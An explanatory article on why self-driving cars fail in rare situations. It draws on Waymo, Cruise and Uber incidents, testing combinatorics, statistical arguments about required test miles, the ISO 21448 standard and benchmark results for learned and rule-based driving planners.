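A single release introduced the school-bus conflict, but a second wrong priority may have been in the software for much longer. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo last amended on 2 July, covers 3,871 vehicles and software dating back to March 2022. Waymo's robotaxis began using freeways in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles and Phoenix only in November 2025, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* (2026). The fleet had little chance to encounter the problem before then.

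Waymo lists 13 cases of its cars entering construction zones. Six were in Phoenix, one on 11 April 2026 and five on 19 April, when cars drove past ramp closure signs they didn't recognise and into planned roadworks. Waymo attributes these entries to recognition failures, and its account shows no sign of a conflict between rules. The company restricted freeway driving until it had measures in place to make its cars more aware of closures.

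The other seven happened in the Bay Area on 18 May, after those measures. The cars drove between the cones marking a closed lane and into an active construction zone. Waymo told NHTSA that the automated driving system had been "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards and/or failing to recognize" the zone.

Waymo doesn't name the other hazards. In CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*, passenger Elliot Slade described a trip that month in which lanes were merging and cars were "all over the place". He said there were construction signs and lights ahead and police in the distance, and the robotaxi sped up. In traffic like that, a coned-off lane may be the emptiest part of the road, so a planner that gives too much weight to keeping clear of merging cars could choose it, even though there may be workers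 further along.

The "and/or" in Waymo's explanation may be accurate rather than evasive. Suppose, with invented numbers, that staying in the open lane has a penalty of 50 because a truck is squeezing in, and that entering a construction zone has a penalty of 100. If the car is only 40% sure that the cones mark a construction zone, driving between them has an expected penalty of 40, so it goes in. If better recognition raises its confidence to 90%, the expected penalty becomes 90 and the car stays out. Raising the construction-zone penalty to 150 would also keep it out, even at 40% confidence, because the expected penalty would then be 60. Since either change would have prevented the entry in a planner like this, there may be no fact about whether poor recognition or the low penalty was the real cause.

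Waymo's update improves recognition of construction zones and ranks them higher against other freeway hazards. It also makes the car slow down when it detects that it may be in one. Slowing down doesn't require a definite detection, and it reduces the harm when the other two changes fail. Waymo began installing the update on 16 June and began resuming freeway trips on 25 June.

### The November freeway ban

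The entries started again in the autumn, when three Waymo cars drove into a stretch of US Route 101 near Burlingame that was closed for construction. Rzeczpospolita's *Policja spowalniała ruch. Robotaksówka Waymo próbowała ominąć radiowozy* dates this to 5 November. The next day, on Interstate 280 in San Francisco, another Waymo tried to get past California Highway Patrol cars during a traffic break, in which police slow or hold all traffic behind them.

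On 11 November, the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo from running driverless cars on the state's freeways, calling the cars "an imminent hazard to public safety". The DMV noted that the latest incidents came after Waymo had taken corrective action for the ones in May. According to CBS News, the ban will stay until Waymo shows that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other roadway situations. Waymo said the incidents on Route 101 involved no collisions or injuries. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* reported that Waymo also suspended freeway service in other states but kept carrying passengers on ordinary streets.

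Waymo filed two more recalls on 19 November, one of them for cars that enter a closed freeway lane and keep driving in it. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* (2026) reported the next day that the company was still working on a remedy. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026), a car site's summary of the filings, counts eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. Neither article attributes the incidents to one rule wrongly overriding another, so it isn't clear whether the June repair left the old conflict in place or the cars failed to recognise new kinds of closure.

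Sources also disagree on the number of vehicles. AutoSpies gives 4,488, across Waymo's fifth- and sixth-generation systems. The Machine Record, a register of AI incidents, lists a report that gives 3,871. The June recall, which covered only the fifth generation, had the same figure, so the reporter may have reused it.

The traffic break is easier to interpret, although Waymo hasn't published a cause. Passing a slow vehicle is normal on a freeway. A police car driving slowly on purpose also counts as a slow vehicle, so the Waymo needs a separate rule to recognise when to stay behind.

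The other November recall concerns officers who direct traffic by hand. According to AutoSpies, a Waymo stopped for an officer's signal at an intersection on 8 May 2026. Passing traffic then briefly hid the officer from the car's sensors. The intersection looked clear, so the car moved forward and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction.

Here the car probably dropped the instruction to stop rather than ranking another rule above it. A planner that checks many times a second whether an officer is signalling "stop" can drop the instruction as soon as a van hides the officer. Ranking the officer's signal higher wouldn't help, because the rule stops applying when the planner can't see the signal. The car needs to remember the signal and obey it until the officer changes it or leaves. Someone also has to define how the car can tell that the officer has left. Waymo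 completed its update for this problem on 6 November.

### Cruise in San Francisco, October 2023

In an earlier and much more serious case, a car from Cruise, a robotaxi company that General Motors has since closed, moved when it should have stayed still. On the evening of 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a woman crossing a street in San Francisco and threw her into the path of the robotaxi. The robotaxi braked hard, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her underneath, and dragged her about 20 feet at up to roughly 7 mph. She survived with serious injuries.

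Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to investigate, and released the firm's technical report in January 2024. After a crash, the software could either keep the car where it was or pull it out of traffic. It classified this crash as a side impact and pulled over. Exponent found that the woman's lower legs were visible to one of the car's side cameras, but the software didn't classify them as part of a person or track them.

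Pulling over after a minor crash is normally good driving because it keeps the car from blocking the road or being hit from behind, and many people would choose it to reach a minimal risk condition. Whoever wrote the rule presumably had in mind a scraped door, not a person under the car. Covering 20 feet at 7 mph or less takes about two seconds, long enough for a planner to revise its plan many times, but each new plan started from the same wrong account of what the car had hit.

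Cruise recalled 950 vehicles in November 2023 and updated the software so that the car would remain stationary after a crash like this one. It estimated that without the update, a similar crash with a risk of serious injury could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Ordinary test driving would be unlikely to reveal such a rare case, but an engineer might have found it by asking what the car should do when it has hit something it can't identify.

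A self-driving car should usually stay still when people may be on foot nearby. After a crash, a robotaxi that waits too long holds up traffic and may be hit from behind at city speeds, but one that moves too early can crush somebody. The case for waiting was even stronger for the cars that had stopped for a school bus, because it would have delayed them by a few seconds. On a freeway, however, stopping in a lane where traffic moves at 65 mph endangers the car's passengers and the drivers behind it, so a developer can't get the ranking right everywhere by putting "don't move" at the top.

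### Were these priorities written or learned?

Waymo used the word "prioritize" or "prioritizing" in both the school-bus and the construction-zone recalls. The word could refer to the order of two lines of code, a pair of weights, or a tendency a neural network learned in training. Both times, Waymo left the space for the cause of the defect blank on NHTSA's form.

In its school-bus filing, Waymo wrote that it had "designed the ADS to include features" that avoid holding up priority vehicles, which sounds like deliberate engineering. The first cars received the correction six days after the committee approved it, but that speed shows little because the engineers had already developed it in October. But Waymo also says the car's trajectories come from a large learned model. Training could have rewarded that model for getting out of the way of buses, and Waymo might still call the result a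 feature.

How far anyone can trust the repair depends on whether it is in a line of code or a trained network. If it is in code, an engineer can confirm that the car will stay stopped while it detects active signals, whatever it predicts about the bus. If it is in a trained network, even testing with thousands of simulated school buses would show Waymo only how often the car behaves correctly in those tests. Violations after the repair would therefore be less surprising with a network, though in either case unrecognised signals or a wrong answer from a remote worker could explain them.

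The car's records from even one of the later incidents could narrow this down, if they show whether the software detected the signals, what it predicted the bus would do, and how it scored waiting compared with driving on. NHTSA has the power to ask Waymo for these records but may keep the answers confidential, as it has with the number of incidents.

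## Why can engineers not list every combination of weather, road and human action?

Waymo could fix how its cars ranked a stopped school bus only after the ranking failed on the road. To find such faults beforehand, engineers need a list of situations to test, and that list grows very quickly.

Suppose an engineer describes a street with 12 variables. They might include the weather, the light, the road surface, the car's speed, the distance to an obstacle, what is in the next lane and what the nearest pedestrian does. If each variable has 5 possible values, the number of combinations is

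5¹² = 244,140,625.

One computer simulating one combination per second would need almost eight years to run them all, but a thousand computers would finish in under three days. With 20 variables, there are about 95 trillion combinations, and a thousand computers would need about 3,000 years.

Five values per variable is also very coarse. At 80 km/h, the swerve around the ladder worked only if the ladder first appeared between about 26.5 and 42 metres ahead. An engineer who tested distances of 10, 25, 50, 75 and 100 metres would miss that whole range. People also change what they are doing. If a pedestrian can walk on, stop or turn back each second, there are 59,049 possible sequences of actions over ten seconds. Adding a cyclist who also has three choices each second raises that to almost 3.5 billion.

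Someone also has to decide what the car should do in each case. *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (2018) gives the example of a car that runs a red light to escape an out-of-control truck behind it. Whether that is correct depends on how much it endangers other people, and the paper calls correctness "a concept defined by its exceptions". The paper instead measures a continuous quantity, such as the shortest time to collision during a simulated drive, and estimates how often it falls below a safe level in normal traffic. This avoids having to decide the correct action in 244 million cases, but the estimate is only as accurate as the model of normal traffic.

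### Testing every pair

Software testers often use a shortcut called pairwise testing. They choose a small set of tests in which every value of each variable appears at least once with every value of each other variable. Twelve variables with five values each form 66 pairs, and each pair has 5 × 5 = 25 combinations of values, for a total of 1,650. One test covers 66 of these, so the set needs at least 25 tests. The true minimum is somewhat higher, because with five values per variable, tests can avoid repeating combinations only if there are at most six variables. Still, a few dozen tests can cover every pair of values, far fewer than the 244 million needed to cover every full combination.

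Pairwise testing works well if a failure requires only one or two conditions, as when a camera performs badly on wet roads at night. The original swerve rule failed only when three conditions occurred together: a high speed, an obstacle too close to stop for, and a child in the next lane. A pairwise set would include every pair of these conditions, but the pairs could be in three separate tests, and the car might pass all of them.

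Twelve variables with five values each produce 27,500 combinations of three values. A set of 25 tests covers at most 5,500 of them, or 20%, and at most 4% of the combinations of four. Covering every combination of three takes at least 125 tests, and covering every combination of six takes at least 15,625, which is still practical in simulation. But nobody knows in advance how many conditions will combine to cause the next failure.

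The method also tests only the values on the list. If the engineer's five options for the next lane are empty, car, truck, cyclist and debris, no test will include a child there. Koopman gives examples of context that such a list could easily leave out: families walking to worship on Friday evenings, students running across a busy road from the bus just before class, and Halloween. He also asks how a car would respond to a student with a large stop sign printed on their T-shirt.

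### Two cities with the same number of surprises

A developer can test-drive the car and fix each problem that turns up, instead of trying to list every situation in advance. How well this works depends on how often each kind of problem occurs.

Two hypothetical cities, Northville and Southville, have hazards that an autonomous car can't yet handle. Northville has 1,000 types, and the car meets each one once every 10 million miles on average. Southville has a million types, and the car meets each one once every 10 billion miles on average. In both cities, the car meets one of these hazards about every 10,000 miles, so a developer looking only at the failure rate couldn't tell the cities apart.

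After 100 million miles, a fleet in either city has met about 10,000 surprises. In Northville, each type has turned up about ten times, and there is a 96% chance that none is still missing. In Southville, the expected number of appearances for each type is 0.01, so the fleet has met only about 1% of them. Suppose the engineers repair every type the fleet has met and never introduce a new fault:

| | Northville | Southville |
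|---|---|---|
| Types of hazard | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Types met after 100 million miles | Nearly all | About 10,000 |
| Miles per surprise before repairs | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Miles per surprise after repairs | About 220 million | About 10,100 |

Koopman (2018) made this argument in slides for a NASA workshop, comparing a case with 100 types of surprise to one with 100,000. In the second case, a billion miles of testing and repairs increased the distance between surprises only from 1 million miles to 1.01 million. His post *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) concludes that a heavy tail could keep a simple process of driving, failing and fixing from working.

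He compares it to studying a million lottery tickets to learn what the prizes are. The sample would be large, but it probably wouldn't include the jackpot.

A developer can estimate whether its situation is more like Northville's or Southville's by counting how often each type of surprise has occurred. The statistician I. J. Good, developing an idea of Alan Turing's, estimated the chance that the next surprise is of a new type as the share of past surprises whose type has appeared exactly once. After 100 million miles, that share is almost zero in Northville and about 99% in Southville. Waymo could make this calculation from its own records, but outsiders can't.

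The public record is weaker evidence. Waymo's recalls have covered obstacles in the road, school buses, flooded lanes, construction zones, closed freeway lanes and officers directing traffic. This list resembles Southville because it has so few repeats, but recalls are a biased sample, since a company has no reason to recall its cars for a problem it has already fixed.

The count also depends on what makes two situations the same type. If the closed freeway lanes of November 2026 count as another version of May's construction zones, the list includes the same type twice. The grouping also matters for repairs, because a fix for only one arrangement of cones would remove one type out of a million, while a fix that taught the car to recognise any closed lane might remove thousands. Koopman accepts that generalising from a few examples to whole classes of unusual situations will help. His argument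 is strongest against a developer who patches each failure separately.

He is also doubtful because the world keeps changing, so the list of hazards is never final, and because retraining on a known problem doesn't always fix it. The table, however, is based on the assumption that every repair works.

### The 275 million miles

Instead of listing hazards, a developer could try to show that its cars kill fewer people per mile than human drivers do. In *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated how much driving that would take. They started from the 32,719 road deaths in the United States in 2013, or 1.09 for every 100 million miles driven.

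Suppose driverless cars were exactly as dangerous as that. The chance of a death in any one mile would be F = 0.0000000109, and the chance of driving n miles without one would be (1 − F)ⁿ. To have 95% confidence that the cars are no worse than human drivers, a developer needs a clean record so long that cars with the human death rate would have only a 5% chance of achieving it:

(1 − F)ⁿ = 0.05

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − F) ≈ 2.996 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles.

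A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover the required distance of roughly 275 million miles. This is a best case, because it assumes that nobody dies. If one person dies, the required distance rises to about 435 million miles.

Measuring the death rate takes far longer than showing that it is below a limit. Kalra and Paddock calculate that to estimate it to within 20%, the cars would have to drive until about 96 people had died. At the human death rate, that would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same hundred cars. If the cars are safer than human drivers, it would take even longer because deaths would be rarer.

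### What 200 million miles change

When RAND published these figures, Google's cars had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode. Waymo has now driven more than 200 million without a driver. At its autumn 2025 rate of two million miles a week, it would reach 275 million in about nine more months, so that distance is now feasible for one company.

Fleets this large already provide a lot of data about injuries, which are about 70 times as common as deaths. If a fleet injured people at human drivers' rate of 77 per 100 million miles, about 125 million miles of driving would be enough to estimate that rate to within 20%.

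But Kalra and Paddock asked whether a developer could prove its cars safe before selling rides to the public. Waymo drove most of its miles while carrying passengers, so other road users faced whatever risk the cars posed while the company gathered evidence.

The human death rate used as a benchmark also has to come from similar driving. The figure of 1.09 covers all vehicles, including motorcycles, on all roads. If human drivers on the streets where robotaxis operate have half that death rate, the distance doubles to 550 million miles.

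Waymo also changed its software over the course of those 200 million miles. The fleet drove only about 18 million miles on the release that introduced the school-bus fault before Waymo corrected it. Most of the software carries over from one release to the next, but some of the old evidence no longer applies after each update. Counting every release as a new driver would be too strict, because no release would be in use long enough to show a human-level death rate.

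Even 200 million miles would give a fleet only a 2% chance of meeting any particular one of Southville's hazards.

### The curse of rarity

Even when the data includes a rare event, a learned system may not learn much from it. Liu and Feng (2022), in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, call this problem the curse of rarity, in which most of the available data contains almost no information about the events that matter. They distinguish it from the better-known curse of dimensionality, in which the amount of data needed grows exponentially with the number of variables.

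A neural network learns by averaging many small corrections to its settings, one from each training example. Suppose an ordinary example pushes one setting up or down by 1 at random, a near miss pushes it up by 100, and one example in a million is a near miss. Over a million examples, the random pushes typically add up to about 1,000 in one direction or the other, far more than the single push of 100 from the near miss. The pushes from near misses match the random ones only after about 100 million examples, when each total is about 10,000.

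Liu and Feng prove a general version. If a share ρ of the examples is critical and the contributions of the rest average to zero, the variance of the correction is at least 1/ρ times what it would be if the ordinary examples' contributions were removed. With one critical example in a million, the variance is at least a million times as large. The proof assumes that the typical size of a correction doesn't depend on whether the example is critical. Liu and Feng consider this assumption realistic mainly early in training.

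Engineers could train the network on critical examples alone, but they would have to find them first. Liu and Feng point out that the network needs not only crashes but also near misses in which the car did the right thing. Even a recording of a crash may contain much uneventful driving.

Engineers can also create rare events in simulation, but common methods of sampling these events become less reliable as variables are added. Liu and Feng say that most tests of this kind therefore cover short scenes with only a few road users. They also wrote that driverless cars were much less safe than human drivers and not yet on the market. That description is out of date now that robotaxis are in service, but the statistical argument doesn't depend on it.

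### ISO 21448 and the unknown unsafe situation

ISO 21448, the standard on "safety of the intended functionality" that the International Organization for Standardization published in 2022, covers harm that a vehicle causes when none of its parts has broken. In these cases, the sensors and software work as designed, but the design isn't good enough for the situation. The standard sorts situations by whether they are hazardous and whether the developer knows about them.

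| | The car responds safely | The car responds unsafely |
|---|---|---|
| **Engineers know the situation** | A ladder in the lane and nothing in the next one | A child in the next lane, after a test has exposed the faulty swerve rule |
| **Engineers don't know it** | A mattress in the lane, which nobody tested but the car brakes for anyway | A child behind a parked van, before anyone has thought of it |

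Developers deal with known unsafe situations by changing the design or by keeping the car away from them. They look for unknown ones by analysing how sensors and rules could fail, running randomised simulations and driving long distances, and can then deal with those they find in the same way. They can't find every unsafe situation, and the standard doesn't require them to, but it does require evidence that the remaining risk is acceptably low.

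*Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) argues that the terminology of industry safety standards emphasises identified hazards and assumes human supervision, and that driverless operation in an open world needs a broader definition of safety. ISO 21448 partly addresses this criticism by making developers responsible for unidentified hazards. But a developer still has to argue that the bottom right-hand box is nearly empty without knowing what it contains, and the test miles in Southville would be poor evidence for that.

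### Tempe, 2018

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The nearest crosswalk was 380 feet away. An operator sat in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency, but she was streaming a television show on her phone.

According to the NTSB's final report, the software predicted an object's path from its past positions and a typical goal for its type, such as continuing along the lane for a vehicle. The software assigned no explicit goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. It could still predict from their speed that they would cross, but only while it kept classifying them as pedestrians.

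Uber's automated driving system never classified Elaine Herzberg as a pedestrian. Each time it changed its classification of her, it discarded her past positions, so it lost the evidence that she was moving across the road.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Staying still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Staying still |
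| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and unknown | Alternating between the two |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Staying still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Staying still, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

At 3.9 seconds, the car was 243 feet (74 metres) from the point of impact and travelling at about 45 mph. With the response time and braking assumed for the ladder, it needed about 35 metres to stop.

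The software finally determined that a collision was imminent 1.2 seconds before impact. To prevent hard braking for false alarms, a different rule then suppressed braking for one second while the software checked the hazard and the operator had a chance to act. After that, the software would brake hard only if doing so could avoid the collision entirely. Hard braking could no longer do that, so the car began to slow gently and hit Herzberg at 39 mph. Braking hard from 1.2 seconds, after the same 0.3-second delay, would have cut the impact speed to about 27 mph.

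Templeton (2019), in *New NTSB report is out*, first wrote that the software couldn't classify anyone as a pedestrian away from a crosswalk. He later corrected this, and added that the flaw in predicting such pedestrians' paths played no part in the crash because the software never treated Herzberg as a pedestrian. That seems right, but it makes the gap in the design even wider, because the software had no good response to an unidentified object crossing the road. As Templeton says, a car can detect that an object is about to enter the lane without identifying it.

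Pedestrians were not unusual on that road either. The NTSB cites a count of 66 in one day along about 500 feet of it, although a nearby concert probably raised the number. The city had put up four signs telling people not to cross there, presumably because some people were crossing. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's past positions when its classification changes, and to brake hard even when braking can't prevent a crash but can make it less severe.

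### A flooded road in San Antonio

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded section of a 40 mph road in San Antonio, Texas. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and kept going. ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo recalls its fleet of robotaxis* says the flood swept the car into a creek. Nobody was hurt.

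The car's perception system largely worked here. Slowing down is a sensible response to a puddle, and a flood can look much like a puddle from a distance because the surface doesn't show how deep the water is. But if the water might be too deep, the car needs to stop or find another route rather than just slow down.

Waymo describes the defect as affecting only "higher speed roadways", which suggests that its cars already behaved differently on slower streets. Waymo left the space for the cause blank, but the difference may exist because stopping in a fast lane risks a collision from behind. If so, the defect was partly a conflict between known rules.

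The recall covered 3,791 vehicles, with software going back to March 2022, so the gap may have existed for four years before this flood exposed it. On the day of the incident, Waymo changed its maps and weather controls to keep cars off fast roads when and where flooding was more likely. This change narrows the operational design domain and doesn't require the car to judge the water's depth, but it depends on Waymo knowing where water will collect. Waymo was still developing a permanent remedy on 11 May, when the regulator asked in its letter *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026) for an amended report once the remedy was available.

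### Dark traffic lights in San Francisco

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco and turned off traffic lights across the city. Waymo had foreseen dark traffic lights. According to its *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars treat them as four-way stops but sometimes request confirmation from a remote worker that it is safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. As these requests increased, a backlog built up, and some cars waited in the road for an answer.

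Each of the 1,593 stoppages in Waymo's data lasted at least two minutes, according to *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026). The city's transportation authority (SFCTA) writes that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but it probably counted stoppages as cars. A Waymo spokesperson told The Voice of San Francisco that just over 800 cars entered the area, so some must have stopped more than once.

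People had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. According to the SFCTA, Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. City staff called Waymo's hotline for emergency crews 31 times and once spent 53 minutes on hold.

Waymo has about 70 remote assistants. A rough model with invented numbers shows how a sensible rule for one car can fail when hundreds follow it. Suppose all 70 assistants are free to help these 800 cars and each request takes a minute. If each car asks for help once an hour, about 13 requests arrive each minute and the cars hardly wait. If the traffic lights go out and each moving car asks every eight minutes, 100 requests arrive each minute at first, but the staff can answer only 70. The queue grows until about 240 cars are standing still, each for about three and a half minutes.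 It stops growing only because stationary cars don't reach new intersections.

A test of one car at one dark intersection would never reveal this problem, because it depended on how many other cars were requesting assistance at the same time. RAND's calculation also misses this kind of failure because it treats failures as independent, with the same small chance in every mile, but a blackout, flood or software fault can affect a whole fleet within minutes.

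Waymo has since found a way to tell all its cars about a regional outage, so that they can cross dark intersections without asking. This should prevent the same backlog in another blackout if the message reaches the cars. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that this outage also knocked out mobile phone networks, and an earthquake could do the same and block roads. Koopman thinks companies should plan for earthquakes and hurricanes before their fleets go through one.

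## Do learned planners, emergency stops and remote helpers solve the problem?

Engineers can't list every situation, but they can train a planner to generalise from examples, have the car stop when it can't continue, let it ask a person for help, or keep it away from places where it is likely to fail. Only the planner can help in the last moments before a swerve. A car travelling at 80 km/h that detects a ladder 30 metres ahead can't stop before reaching it or ask for help in time.

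### Learned planners and edited street scenes

The swerve rule failed because its condition covered only vehicles. A learned planner has no such condition. If its training included cars braking for cyclists, dogs and adults, it may also brake for a child where no engineer anticipated one, but this isn't guaranteed.

*ExceptionDrive* (Luo, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tests how well such planners cope with hazards added to photographs of real streets. The researchers started with 850 scenes from nuScenes, a public collection of recorded drives, and 21 types of hazard, grouped into families such as people emerging suddenly, blocked lanes and damaged road surfaces. A vision-language model selected the hazards that made sense in each scene, and an image editor inserted them into the camera views without changing the rest of the street. After automated checks, 3,181 edited scenes remained. The researchers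 inspected 168 of these by hand and accepted 163.

The path that the human driver originally took could run straight through the new hazard, so it was no use as an answer key. Instead, the researchers marked an area that the car had to avoid and scored each planned path by its distance from that area:

score = 0 if the path enters the area, and otherwise min(d/d_safe, 1)

Here d is the smallest gap between the car and the area, and d_safe is the required gap. A car that leaves half a metre where the test requires one metre scores 0.5. A planner's hazard compliance is its average score over all the scenes.

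The best of the seven planners, ST-P3, scored 21.03%, and the worst, DrivoR, scored 4.86%. ST-P3's path entered the hazard area in 78.11% of scenes, which limited its score to 21.89%, so it lost very few points by passing too close. Impromptu VLA changed its path the most when a hazard appeared, by an average of 2.2 metres, but still entered the area in 78.92% of scenes.

These figures probably overstate how often the planners would crash. Each planner produced a single path from a single moment, whereas a real car replans many times a second and might correct itself. Each hazard also appears without warning, because the drive's recorded history stays the same, so a good driver might have been unable to avoid some of them. Luo and colleagues give no human score to show how many. Because the planners worked from edited images, a low score could mean either that a network missed the hazard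 or that it detected the hazard and planned badly.

Learned planners also fail on unedited recordings. *Is Your Trajectory Displacement Safe in Long-tail?* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compared planned paths with an expert driver's in 151 unusual scenes from a Waymo dataset. A planner called Poutine added a threat that the expert's path didn't have in 65% of scenes, and one called RAP did so in 51%. These totals include clumsy driving. Counting only collision risks, the figures were 17% for Poutine and 9% for RAP. Poutine's paths were closer to the expert's on average, but they weren't safer than RAP's.

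### Better rules and hybrids

Rule-based planners sometimes fail simply because they have too few paths to choose from. *RAD-LAD* (Ghosh, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2026) examines PDM-Closed, a rule-based planner that does well in ordinary traffic but badly in unusual scenes. PDM-Closed fixes its possible paths at the start of a drive and can't change lanes, so an obstacle can leave it stuck. The paper's new rule-based planner, RAD, recalculates its possible paths at every step and includes neighbouring lanes, even oncoming ones. When the way is blocked, RAD also reduces its penalties for driving against the lane direction or outside the permitted area.

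The researchers compared the planners on InterPlan, a simulated test that adds obstacles, road users and new destinations to recorded drives. PDM-Closed, the previous best rule-based planner, scored 42. RAD scored 72, which they describe as nearly double, although the increase is 71%. Their learned planner, LAD, built on a small language model, scored 40. A hybrid scored 74 by having LAD propose extra paths and a rule-based scorer choose among all the candidates.

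Most of the improvement therefore came from better rules, and the learned part added two points. But every planner in this test received the map and object positions as clean data instead of camera images, so the scores don't show what would happen if the car failed to detect a child.

The condition under which RAD relaxes rules can also be too broad. A school bus loading children blocks a lane just as a broken-down truck does. Unless the planner has a separate rule for school buses, relaxing the usual penalties could send the car around the bus.

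*Benchmarking Autonomous Driving Planners Across Leaderboards* (Atasever, Reina Corona and colleagues, 2025) compared eight planners in CARLA, a driving simulator. Each drive's score is the percentage of the route completed multiplied by a factor that falls with every infraction. Five of the planners received the positions of other road users directly from the simulator, which amounts to perfect perception.

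| Planner | How it works | Input | Score on long routes | Score on short scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PlanT 2.0 | Learned by imitation | Simulator data | 75.1 | 53.0 |
| CaRL | Learned from rewards | Simulator data | 74.4 | 42.8 |
| PDM-Lite | Hand-written rules | Simulator data | 72.0 | 53.1 |
| TF++ | Learned by imitation | Camera and lidar | 53.6 | 55.9 |
| Diffusion-Planner | Learned path generation | Simulator data | 27.6 | 29.8 |
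| InterFuser | Learned, with a safety module | Cameras and lidar | 25.4 | 25.5 |
| TCP | Learned by imitation | Front camera | 21.9 | 14.7 |
| MTR+MPC | Learned prediction, then optimisation | Simulator data | 20.4 | 30.4 |

The rule-based planner, PDM-Lite, was close to the best on long routes and came second on short scenarios, behind a learned planner that had to work from sensor data. The comparison isn't entirely even, because PDM-Lite was written for CARLA, while Diffusion-Planner and the prediction part of MTR+MPC learned from other datasets.

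Learned planners differed widely in how well they followed traffic rules. CaRL had the best infraction factor on long routes, 0.87 out of a possible 1, because its training reduced the reward when it broke rules. MTR+MPC completed 89.8% of the distance, but its factor was only 0.20 because its optimiser didn't include all the traffic rules. Training can therefore make a planner follow the rules fairly well, but even CaRL broke some, and a good average doesn't guarantee that it will stop for a particular child.

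No type of planner handled obstacles reliably. When construction blocked a lane on a two-way road, TF++ had the highest of the eight scores, at 27.2 out of 100.

### Planners that reason in language

A police officer may signal a car to stop at a green light. Yu and colleagues argue that the main difficulty here is applying a hierarchy of authority rather than perceiving the scene: an officer outranks a traffic signal, and a signal outranks the map. A planner based on a language model may have learned this hierarchy from text, in which case engineers wouldn't need a separate rule for every kind of officer, road worker and crossing guard.

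A correct hierarchy doesn't help if the planner misinterprets the gesture, for example by reading "stop" as "go". *Looking and Listening Inside and Outside* (2026) reports pilot tests of vision-language models on acted and real traffic gestures, and concludes that the models weren't yet reliable enough for safety-critical decisions. The models had no special training on gestures, so later versions may do better. Yu and colleagues also warn that such models can invent objects, such as a traffic light on an open road, or leave out real ones.

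A learned planner can also choose an action that conflicts with its own description of the scene. In *Cognitive Dual-Process Planning for Autonomous Driving with Structured Scene Knowledge*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a model to record details of the scene, including important objects and available lanes, before choosing an action such as "decelerate". After ordinary training on examples, the record and the action were consistent in only 62.15% of complex scenes. For example, the model could identify a hazard directly ahead and then fail to slow down.

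Further training, with a rule-based checker that penalised contradictions, raised the model's consistency to 97.20%. Consistency averaged 85.18% on six sets of unusual scenes and was lowest, at 78.84%, on scenes that required reasoning about traffic signs. A consistent record can also be wrong. If the model leaves out the officer, driving through the green light is still consistent with the record.

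The checker also brings back the problem of narrow rules. One requires the car to stop whenever a red light applies to its lane which, taken literally, would penalise the planner for obeying an officer who waves traffic through.

Reasoning takes time as well. On a powerful graphics processor, Yang and colleagues' model took an average of 0.52 seconds to fill in the full record and 0.40 seconds to give only an action. In the ladder example, the ladder is 30 metres away, and a car with a 0.3-second delay needs about 26.5 metres to complete its sideways move. A 0.40-second delay raises that to 28.8 metres, which just clears the ladder, but with a 0.52-second delay the car needs 31.4 metres and would hit it.

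To save time, a small network classifies each scene as simple or complex, and the model produces the full record only for complex ones. The network wrongly classified 38.62% of the complex traffic-sign scenes as simple, so the model skipped the detailed reasoning they needed. Ghosh and colleagues' LAD is faster, at about 0.1 seconds with text, because it only fills a few words into a fixed sentence. Those words describe the type of scene and the car's manoeuvre, which is much less than an explanation of whose instruction takes priority.

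Language models may be more useful as advisers. Luo and colleagues used one model to generate a warning about possible hazards, then gave it to a second model that chose a broad strategy, such as stopping or yielding. The choice was acceptable in 70.71% of cases with the warning and 51.86% without it. Even with the warning, the choice was not cautious enough in 29.18% of hazardous cases.

### When stopping is dangerous

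A car can reach a minimal risk condition by stopping, even if it can't interpret the scene or tell what went wrong. This works well on a quiet street, where the main danger comes from the car's own movement.

On a freeway, much of the danger comes from other vehicles. Suppose a robotaxi stops in a lane where traffic moves at 65 mph. A driver behind it who reacts in 1.5 seconds and brakes at 7 m/s² needs about 104 metres to stop. If a truck ahead of that driver changes lanes and reveals the robotaxi only 60 metres away, the driver will hit it at about 55 mph unless there is room to steer around it.

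The robotaxi could continue to the hard shoulder instead, but it would be driving with the same software or sensors that triggered the stop. Cruise's car dragged a woman while pulling over, which shows that moving to a safer place can do more harm than staying still. Developers therefore need rules for choosing where to stop, and the car needs information about traffic, visibility and anyone nearby to apply them.

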